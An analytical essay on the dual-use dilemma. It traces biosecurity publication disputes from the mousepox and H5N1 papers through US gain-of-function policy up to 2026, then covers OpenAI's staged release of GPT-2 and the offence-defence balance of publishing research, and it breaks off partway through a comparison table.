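# The dual-use dilemma, from biosecurity to the release of AI models

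## How biologists came to define the dilemma, from mousepox to the H5N1 papers (2001–2012)

The dual-use dilemma arises when the same knowledge or technology can help people or harm them, and someone has to decide whether to produce it, publish it or withhold it. Physicists faced the problem early, with nuclear fission. Its present form comes from biology, where a few virus experiments after 2001 led scientists, journal editors and security officials to argue about what should be published. AI developers later adopted much of the vocabulary.

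The decision usually involves a well-meaning researcher and someone else who might misuse the work. That second person could be a terrorist or a government, or might not exist. The philosopher Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, sets three conditions for a dual-use problem: someone is considering a project likely to create or spread knowledge, that knowledge has both good and bad uses, and the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether going ahead is permissible. The third condition narrows the definition most, since a great deal of knowledge meets the first two.

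A researcher can withhold a finding (the fact that something is possible), a method, a physical sample, computer code, or the weights of a trained AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A journal can publish a finding without the method, and the hardest fight of the period was over that compromise.

"Dual use" also has an older meaning in arms control, where it describes civilian technology that has military uses. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2017) recounts how the United States and its NATO allies built export controls on this idea during the Cold War to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union. The older meaning classifies uses by who the user is, while the one biologists adopted classifies them by whether they help or hurt. A vaccine for soldiers is therefore military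 but benign, and a cult's poisoning of a salad bar is civilian but harmful. The older meaning survived in export law and resurfaced at an awkward time in 2012.

### Mousepox, polio and the anthrax letters

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive to control wild mice. They had altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not endanger people, and were surprised to find that the new virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Selgelid (2009) explains in *Governance of dual-use research* that the result caused alarm because vaccination was the only defence against smallpox, which had no known treatment, and the result implied that someone might get around the vaccine.

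Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, thinks most people might not have noticed the paper if not for the attacks of 11 September, seven months later, and the letters containing anthrax spores that followed. The letters killed five people and injured seventeen. Until then, officials had been concerned mainly with state weapons programmes and with biosafety, the prevention of accidental exposure and release. They now added biosecurity, the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse.

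In 2002 a group at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus from scratch, using the published genetic sequence. The researchers said they did it to warn that terrorists might not need a natural virus. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a resolution criticising the publication, but it did not pass.

A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, reviewed the mousepox and polio papers and defended their publication. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink Report. The committee reasoned that the mousepox techniques were already in the literature, and that the surprising result was worth knowing because it showed defenders what to prepare for. It said the approach used in the polio work gave a terrorist no technical advantage.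 This defence does not answer Selgelid's objection that the danger of the mousepox paper depended on who might get hold of smallpox virus, and that any detailed information on that was classified. The authors and editors could judge the science well enough, but they did not have the information they needed to judge the risk.

### The Fink Report and "research of concern"

The committee released its report in 2003 and published it in 2004. It held that biologists have a moral duty to avoid contributing to biological weapons, while granting that no one can guarantee how others will use a result. Its central proposal was a list of seven "experiments of concern", which informed scientists should review before anyone does them or, failing that, before anyone publishes them in full. These are experiments that would:

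- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The National Academies committee wanted review to begin with the biosafety committees that some 400 institutions had already registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Hard cases would go to a national committee and possibly to the NIH director. The Academies committee wanted the check this early because by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the researchers have often described the work to colleagues and at conferences.

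The committee asked for much less at the publication stage. It left the decision to scientists and journals, and welcomed a February 2003 statement in which a group of editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose likely harm outweighed their benefit. It argued for openness partly because nobody can challenge a result if the paper leaves out how the work was done. It also endorsed a 1985 Reagan administration directive that keeps basic research open unless the government formally classifies it, and opposed any new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. The committee argued that vague categories would scare researchers away from biodefence, which it judged at the time to be a greater danger than the publication of a harmful paper.

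Selgelid doubted that self-governance would be enough, because scientists need publications for their careers and are likely to value science over security. He also doubted government censors, whom he expected to have the opposite bias and too little scientific expertise.

The government did create the advisory board the committee had asked for, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but its advice was not binding. When its members voted unanimously in 2005 that *Science* should publish a reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, the journal's editor wrote that he would have published it whatever they said.

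In 2007 the board defined "dual-use research" as legitimate life science that could yield information open to misuse. Nearly all life science fits that description, as Rappert (2014) notes in *Why has not there been more research of concern?*, so the board added a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). It covers research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" excludes results that would need much further work to become dangerous, and "reasonably" means researchers do not have to answer for consequences nobody could have foreseen. Both words require judgement, and the board gave no way to measure either.

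In practice, reviewers flagged very few papers. Rappert reports that of 74,000 biology submissions to the Nature Publishing Group between 2005 and 2008, staff marked 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. This could mean that few submissions were dangerous or that reviewers missed some that were.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that seldom infects people and rarely passes between them, but it often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The true death rate may be lower, because people who never see a doctor are not counted. Nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals.

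In 2011 two groups with NIH funding, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported that they had produced viruses derived from H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Ferrets are the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or enhanced property. The work fell under two categories on the Fink list, easier spread and changed host range. Yet the early review that the Fink committee had wanted was not in place, and the Congressional Research Service found that NIH did not know the implications of its grantees' results until they submitted their manuscripts to journals, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

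The first copies reached members of the NSABB on 12 October 2011, and the board deliberated for five and a half weeks, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes. On 20 December the government announced the members' unanimous advice that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials would meanwhile work on a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need.

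The members published their reasons in January, in an article that appears with the other official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called their advice "unprecedented" for the life sciences. They gave it because of the size of the possible harm, a pandemic that might kill more people than the 1918 flu. They also thought the world could get most of the benefit without the methods, because the valuable finding was that H5N1 could adapt to mammals at all, and governments could start preparing with that knowledge alone.

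Both journals conditionally agreed in principle to cut material from the papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for getting the missing material to every responsible scientist who asked for it. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind to allow time for discussion, but the halt lasted a year.

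In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and the cut versions of both papers under tight security. They favored full publication, but only after a public communications effort and a safety review. Their main argument was that laboratories monitoring bird flu could watch for the changes the two groups had found, and that vaccine developers might use the details too. Some participants added that cutting the papers would not hide much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. However, Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the NSABB during the dispute, describe the meeting in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) as attended almost exclusively by influenza researchers.

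The virologist Vincent Racaniello made a different argument for openness, quoted in *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011). He said that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem, and that a list of approved readers would leave them out. This is a good objection to selective sharing, because whoever draws up the list can only include people whose need is already apparent.

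Much of the dispute over redacting the H5N1 papers is about whether the benefit came from their main findings or from the details. Removing the details did little harm if the main findings were enough. But if surveillance laboratories needed the details, removing them harmed public health, and the only remedy was a way to get them to the right people.

### How the middle option disappeared

No such channel existed, and export law made it hard to build one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Commerce Department controls exports of listed technologies, including technical information about dangerous pathogens. "Fundamental research" is exempt, but only if researchers ordinarily publish and share it broadly and the government does not review it for security reasons before publication. A paper printed in full therefore needs no licence. If the government has the sensitive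 part withheld, the exemption is in doubt, and sending that part to a foreign laboratory, or showing it to a foreign colleague inside the United States, can require a licence. Violations can bring fines and prison. Many of the people with the strongest claim to the H5N1 details worked abroad, in countries where the virus was circulating, so the rules most hindered the readers the plan was meant to serve.

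Redaction also faced diplomatic and practical obstacles. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that shared flu samples were to share in the benefits of the research, and those that had supplied viruses might resent Americans deciding who could read the results. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to run the system.

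When the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, officials told its members that redacting the papers would trigger export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible. Imperiale and Casadevall write that this effectively forced a yes-or-no decision.

The members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity now had revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications. The majority held that the information would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also saw more value in the work for surveillance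 than they had before, and they feared that withholding the papers would damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on.

The six dissenters concluded that the same Fouchier manuscript was "immediately and directly enabling". The virus appeared to them to spread between ferrets and to be as harmful as its natural parent. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

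So the two camps disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, as well as about how to weigh the risks. It is less clear what the vote itself shows, because both the evidence and the options had changed between December and March, and a member who still preferred partial publication could no longer vote for it. Some of the twelve may have thought the details were safe to publish, while others may only have thought that publishing nothing would be worse. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that NIH officials had picked the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal, and that dropping the middle option merely "kicked the can down the road". *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, the centre Osterholm directed, carried NIH's reply that it had aimed for the most rigorous scientific review. The majority and minority agreed that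 the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively. The White House had just issued its first policy requiring agencies to review such research from the proposal stage on.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Its editors had commissioned their own risk assessment, which favoured full publication, and they announced that they would not consider cutting key details from any paper in future.

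The Dutch government held that Fouchier also needed an export licence under European dual-use rules to send his manuscript to an American journal. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he at first planned to publish without one, though a ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison. The government granted the licence in late April, and *Science* published the paper soon afterwards. The Dutch courts were left to consider whether the state could demand a licence for a scientific paper. A lower court sided with the government, but an appeals court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

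## Why critics call the label too broad, and how US biology policy replaced it (2007–2026)

Philosophers began arguing over the definition of dual use several years before the H5N1 papers. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid published a long ethical analysis of dual-use biology in 2007. The bioethicist David Resnik (2009) replied in *What is "Dual Use" Research?* that a definition should be neither so narrow that it misses real dangers nor so wide that control becomes unmanageable. Much of the later criticism amounts to the charge that "dual use" is too wide in this sense.

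Someone could find a harmful use for almost anything, so John Forge (2010), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, made the label depend on circumstances, including whether anyone is able and willing to cause harm. He proposed that knowledge, a technology or an object with some other main purpose counts as dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or make a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will turn it into an improvised one. On this view, fertiliser could be dual use in a country where bombers buy it but not elsewhere.

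Forge's definition narrows the category, but applying it requires knowing what hostile groups can do and want to do, and scientists seldom know either. The word "sufficiently" in the definition also leaves the threshold open. Because Forge limits the harm to weapons, his definition would not cover a brain-scanning method that police used to interrogate dissidents.

### Objections to "dual use" and to "dilemma"

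Imperiale and Casadevall consider the term "dual use" too broad. A car can carry a bomb and a kitchen knife can kill, they point out, so knowing that research could be misused does little to help a reviewer. They are also disappointed with the NSABB's narrower category, DURC. They call its definition reasonably precise, but say people still disagree about what it covers because each case requires weighing risks and benefits, which journal editors and university biosafety committees are not equipped to do. Rather than coin another term, they want scientists and outsiders to first identify the medical problems humanity must solve to protect itself from pandemics, and then have a national board with access to security information vet the risky experiments.

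In *The Limits of Dual Use* (2018), Mahfoud and colleagues object to the contrast between civilian and military uses. They write about brain research, for which the European Union's funding programme required an exclusively civilian focus. This rule does not stop an army from using published results, and it overlooks harm by police forces and intelligence agencies. They want researchers to consider political, security, intelligence and military uses together. Their objection is a serious problem for the export-control meaning of dual use, but a less serious one for the biologists' meaning, which already sorts uses by whether they do harm. However, biologists have tended to picture the person doing the harm as a terrorist.

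In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas also criticizes the word "dilemma", because a dilemma has exactly two options, whereas a scientist can often publish part of a result or restrict who receives it. He adds that these extra options may not resolve the problem, since those that help good users more may also help bad users more. The H5N1 dispute partly supports him, as the advisory board saw a middle option but officials could not make it work. A smaller case went better in 2013, when researchers described a new type of botulinum toxin that had no effective treatment. According to Rappert, they consulted several federal agencies and then agreed with the journal to leave out the genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed.

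Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014), in *From Cases to Capacity?*, object instead that scientists rarely experience a dilemma at all. The H5N1 researchers had followed the safety and security rules and apparently had no ethical qualms. Flu scientists announced their halt only after the board's advice had caused a political row. Fouchier told a Royal Society meeting that the biosecurity community should help regulate research settings "but not the research agenda". Edwards and colleagues think the agenda is what governments most need to discuss, and that treating each experiment as a separate puzzle distracts them from it. They still think dilemmas are useful for teaching scientists about misuse.

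They make a good point about timing. As Rappert notes, the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus in 2005 followed a long line of funded and published studies. Funders had many earlier chances to ask whether they wanted that work to continue. By the time a journal receives a manuscript, the only question left is who may read it.

### What the journals' screening found

Journals that reviewed papers one at a time flagged very few. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals gave extra security review to 3 manuscripts in a sample of 16,000, or about 1 in 5,300. Nature's publisher flagged 28 of 74,000 papers, or about 1 in 2,600. Funders also flagged few proposals. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, singled out three grant proposals by the end of 2006 and two more between 2009 and early 2014. It rejected the last two, but on scientific merit.

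Dangerous papers may be rare. The NSABB expected few cases when it defined DURC, and most biology does not make pathogens more dangerous. If dangerous papers are rare, DURC passes the second half of Resnik's test, because a category that covers one manuscript in several thousand is easy to manage.

Alternatively, reviewers may be unable to recognise the danger, and Rappert gives several reasons to suspect this. The United States had increased its biodefence research funding by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of the money went to the work most likely to cause concern, so one would expect reviewers to have flagged more papers. Few practising scientists know much about how their field could be misused, and fewer know what a would-be attacker could do with a given result. Science also advances in small steps, so an author can usually argue that earlier papers had already disclosed the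 dangerous part.

In a 2007 survey by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said that worry about bioterrorism had led them to change what they studied, whom they worked with or how they reported their work. Only 16 per cent of those approached completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably the most likely to respond. But if even a small share of biologists make such changes, some manuscripts may look harmless because scientists removed the worrying parts before submission.

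The screening rates fit both readings. To distinguish between them, someone would have to check the papers nobody flagged, for instance by giving a random sample to reviewers with security clearances.

### Weighing probability against harm

Once a reviewer does notice a risk, the usual advice is to weigh it. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, quotes Miller and Selgelid's version: multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. The reviewer works out the benefit in the same way and subtracts one from the other:

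expected value = (chance of benefit × size of benefit) − (chance of misuse × size of harm)

Douglas imagines a scientist considering a flu project whose results could lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, or to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. Neither can happen without the project. The chance of the vaccine is 50 per cent and the chance of the attack is 5 per cent. The expected number of lives saved is 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500, and the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000. The project has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives, so the scientist should not start it.

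If the chance of an attack is instead 0.5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 500 lives and the project saves a net 2,000. The project breaks even at 2.5 per cent. Bioterrorist attacks have been so rare that nobody has good evidence for choosing between 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so in a case like this the result depends mostly on a guess about the probability.

Real cases are harder to judge, partly because another laboratory might make the same discovery anyway. The judgement then depends on how much the project changes the chances of each outcome. Evans argues that the benefits also depend on manufacturers producing enough doses, regulators testing them, and health services getting them to the places where a pandemic is likely to start. If those obstacles reduced the chance of benefit in Douglas's example from 50 to 20 per cent, the vaccine would save an expected 1,000 lives, and the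 project would do more expected harm than good if the probability of an attack were above 1 per cent. Evans also warns that scientists are likely to give too much weight to benefits close to them, including their own enjoyment of the work.

Douglas grants most of these difficulties but still wants to keep the calculation as an imperfect indicator that people can override. He argues that expert intuition is open to the same biases, and that writing the numbers down may make those biases easier to spot. To save effort, scientists could follow simple rules and leave the hard cases to a committee. Imperiale and Casadevall do not expect anyone to agree on the numbers. They value the calculation because it makes people discuss each variable, which can lead to better experiments and safer procedures. In the flu example, a team that saw how much depended on the chance of misuse might look for a weaker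 strain that could answer the same question. This is a good reason to require an assessment, but not to let the final figure decide.

### From misuse to accidents: US policy from 2012 to 2025

The US government required this kind of weighing in its first DURC policy, issued in March 2012 during the H5N1 dispute. The policy applied to projects that involved at least one of 15 agents and toxins and at least one of seven categories of experiment. It required an assessment of each project's risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. Imperiale and Casadevall complain that it did not indicate how to quantify the risks or the benefits. A companion policy of 2014 set out what universities and other institutions had to do.

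The list of 15 kept review manageable but missed real dangers. Neither mousepox nor polio was on it, so the two experiments that had started the debate would not have needed review.

Meanwhile, concern was moving from biosecurity to biosafety. In 2014 the public learned of incidents involving anthrax bacteria and H5N1 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health laboratory. Scientists who worried about accidents formed the Cambridge Working Group, and defenders of research freedom formed Scientists for Science. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, the groups' positions were so similar that some people joined both. Some researchers now argued that accidental release was a greater risk than misuse. "Dual use" does not describe this worry well, because a laboratory leak does not involve a second user.

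In October 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review of work likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. Covid-19 made the subject far more political because some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory.

A policy issued in May 2024 combined the two concerns, with DURC as Category 1 and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential as Category 2. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, note a ban on federal funding for either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

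On 5 May 2025, the day before these rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later NIH, in its *Implementation Update*, withdrew its version of the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such work. In June it defined the term as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, as reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Funders paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics found the choice odd because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

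### The 2026 policy

The lasting replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It supersedes the DURC policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the pandemic-pathogen guidance of 2017, and it does not define "dual use". It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes overlap heavily with the Fink Report's 2003 list.

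| Prohibited outcome (2026) | Nearest item on the Fink list |
|---|---|
| Making an agent's effects more harmful | Same, but now includes mirror organisms |
| Disrupting useful immunity or a vaccine | Vaccines only |
| Resisting prevention or treatment, or evading detection | Two separate items |
| Increasing stability, spread or ability to disseminate | Easier spread |
| Changing the hosts or tissues an agent infects | Changed host range |
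| Making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible | None |
| Creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent | None |

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and some scientists fear they could threaten every living thing. The Fink list's item on turning an agent into a weapon no longer appears separately. The last outcome in the table covers work like the 1918 flu reconstruction, whose publication the NSABB had unanimously supported. The consequences for experiments that match the list have changed even more than the list itself. The Fink committee wanted experts to review such experiments beforehand, whereas the government now refuses to fund them.

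Officials call this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the old approach relied on a limited list of pathogens. The policy now covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, so it would include a modified mousepox virus, which the old list left out. But much ordinary research on infectious disease also involves such agents, and only the condition about societal consequences keeps it out of the prohibited class. Whether Resnik's worry about unmanageable breadth applies here therefore depends on how officials read that condition.

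Before applying for funding, a researcher must declare in writing whether a project is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, the researcher and a review group of at least five people at the institution first analyze its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, they then write a full assessment and a plan that includes changes to the experiment. A single national review board, independent of the funding agency, recommends whether the work can proceed, normally within 90 days. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

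The board may also audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the "no" declarations each year. These audits could show how often researchers overlook or deny a risk, a check that the journals' screening lacked.

The prohibition does not cover purely computational research, such as using software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as being of concern. Once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent, the full policy applies. This line between designing and making is fairly easy to enforce, but it fits poorly with the policy's definition of harmful consequences, which can include an "information hazard", because a dangerous design could be such a hazard before anybody builds it. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

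The prohibition is also less absolute than it looks. The U.S. Government introduces the policy by declaring that some research should not happen "in any circumstance". But in a footnote to the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, it acknowledges that some research will help produce medical countermeasures, and tells readers to weigh this benefit against the possible harm. Because the footnote is attached to the definition, this weighing can affect whether a project counts as prohibited. The policy gives no method for weighing the two, and Imperiale and Casadevall criticized the 2012 version for the same omission.

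NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) writes in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the government has explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research for the first time, and he calls the new framework a "paradigm shift". The American Society for Microbiology replied that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather see investment in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

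Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government meant to "put a chill on" infectious disease research in general. The policy's text partly supports Lipsitch's complaint. A project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome can be prohibited, while one that "could potentially" have that outcome can go to review, and the policy does not define the line between the two.

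NIH is also revising its ordinary safety rules. A draft it released in August, described in its *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend guidelines written for genetic engineering to all biohazards, whether or not anyone might misuse them.

The effect of the July policy now depends largely on how agencies interpret it. Counting from the policy's date, they had 90 days to set up the national review board (until 18 October) and 120 days to issue guidance (until 17 November), though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, or until mid-January 2027. Neither the board nor the guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but agencies can post such documents with little publicity. NIH's July notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until both the board and the guidance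 are in place.

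## GPT-2 and the question of what AI researchers should publish (2018–2026)

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Brundage, Avin and colleagues in February 2018, is the closest thing AI has to the Fink Report. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including the AI laboratory OpenAI. They called AI a dual-use field in both the arms-control sense and the biologists' sense. They expected it to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as impersonating someone with a synthetic voice.

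Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they study, and should warn the people affected when they foresee harm. AI should borrow good practice from fields with longer experience of dual use, such as computer security, and should bring more kinds of expert into the discussion. They also wanted researchers to explore assessing a paper's risks before publication and giving access to some work through a central licensing body. Much of the argument over the next two years was about whether AI researchers should copy computer security.

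### The staged release of GPT-2

A language model continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on millions of web pages, could write several coherent paragraphs this way. OpenAI built four versions of different sizes, and the larger ones generally wrote better.

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper and released the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security.

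OpenAI planned a staged release, in which it would publish the smaller versions first and study them before publishing the stronger ones. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, along with samples of text from all four versions, then one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

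In the meantime, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. This was a small working example of the selective sharing that US officials could not arrange for the H5N1 papers. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone.

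### What the nine months of study found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story and asked readers whether the result was credible. They used only the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for the newspaper's own articles. In a second study, which used unselected output, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

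Computers were better than people at spotting GPT-2's text. OpenAI's simplest detector, tested on an even mix of human and machine writing, was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version of the model and 74 per cent for the largest. A stronger detector, built on a different language model, RoBERTa, reached about 95 per cent on the largest. In separate research, untrained people scored 54 per cent unaided, barely better than guessing, and 72 per cent with a tool that highlights telltale word choices.

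Even when a detector is 95 per cent accurate, most of the text it flags can be genuine if fake text is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are fake and that the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the fake posts and 95 per cent of the genuine ones. It catches 95 fakes but also flags 495 genuine posts, so only about 16 per cent of the 590 flagged posts are fake. Retraining the generator makes detection harder. The accuracy of one OpenAI detector fell to 76 per cent after researchers trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews.

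OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it but almost nobody preparing to do it. The discussion had declined by May, and those involved seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest it was worried about. They say they could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

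### The case against withholding it

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published one, he acknowledged dangers but said they were a reason for more openness, because researchers need the tools to guard against them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces this argument to computer security too.

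Critics also complained that withholding the model was futile. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built their own version of GPT-2 and published it in August 2019, partly to show that a malicious person could do the same. OpenAI largely conceded the point. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated people could reproduce the larger versions whatever the company did, because it had already described the model and released a small version. They defended the delay as a way to gain time to study the risks and to let the public become more sceptical of what it reads.

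Advocates of open science objected that outsiders could not check or build on a model they did not have, and that few universities could afford to train one. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that private sharing should not disadvantage researchers with little computing power. A University of Washington team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, argued that defenders need the generator itself to build good detectors.

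OpenAI's results only partly support the Grover team. OpenAI's best detector was not a generator, and other researchers could train a detector without the weights, using the samples OpenAI had published in May. But those samples showed only how the original GPT-2 wrote, so anyone preparing for retrained versions needed a model to retrain. As with the H5N1 papers, the case for release depended on which part of the work defenders needed.

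Misuse would have been low whether the model was harmless or the precaution succeeded, so the low level of misuse does not show whether the delay worked. The Brown replication is better evidence, because it had made a comparable model available to anyone since August, and by November OpenAI had still seen no significant attempt at misuse. GPT-2 was therefore probably not very dangerous when used by the people OpenAI could observe.

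Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also set out to replicate GPT-2 and announced that he would publish the result. Unlike Gokaslan and Cohen, he decided against it after talking to other researchers. He was concerned with the habit his release would encourage, rather than only what it would change, which had been the Brown students' question. In an essay explaining his decision, he said that the field needed accepted habits of caution before someone eventually built a truly dangerous system, and that this mattered more than GPT-2 itself.

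### Who gains more from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe, then both at Oxford, turned this disagreement into questions about whether publishing knowledge helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent misuse. They call this the offence-defence balance of knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If they would, publication adds little danger. They then ask whether attackers could use what they read, since some publications contain everything needed and others are useless without money, equipment or skill. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this range depends on the form of publication. A paper helps experts,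 code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

Publication helps defenders little if they would have found the knowledge themselves. Otherwise, the benefit depends on whether an effective defence exists and how easily it can reach everyone at risk.

Researchers often say that a risky paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument from their analysis and tell researchers to ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a harmful result, and each expects one of the others to do so. Each can then conclude that its own paper makes no difference, and all ten publish, although a shared rule would have kept the result private.

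This is a good reason to set norms for a field, but a less convincing reason for a single laboratory to hold back when its rival will certainly publish next month. Holding back would then achieve nothing immediate, as an expected-value calculation like Douglas's would show. The rule makes most sense if one thinks, as Leahy did, that restraint now makes others more likely to hold back too.

Here is how the main questions apply to three cases:

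| | Software flaw | Pathogen finding | Text generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Less often, since few have the expertise | Some governments would; most others would not |
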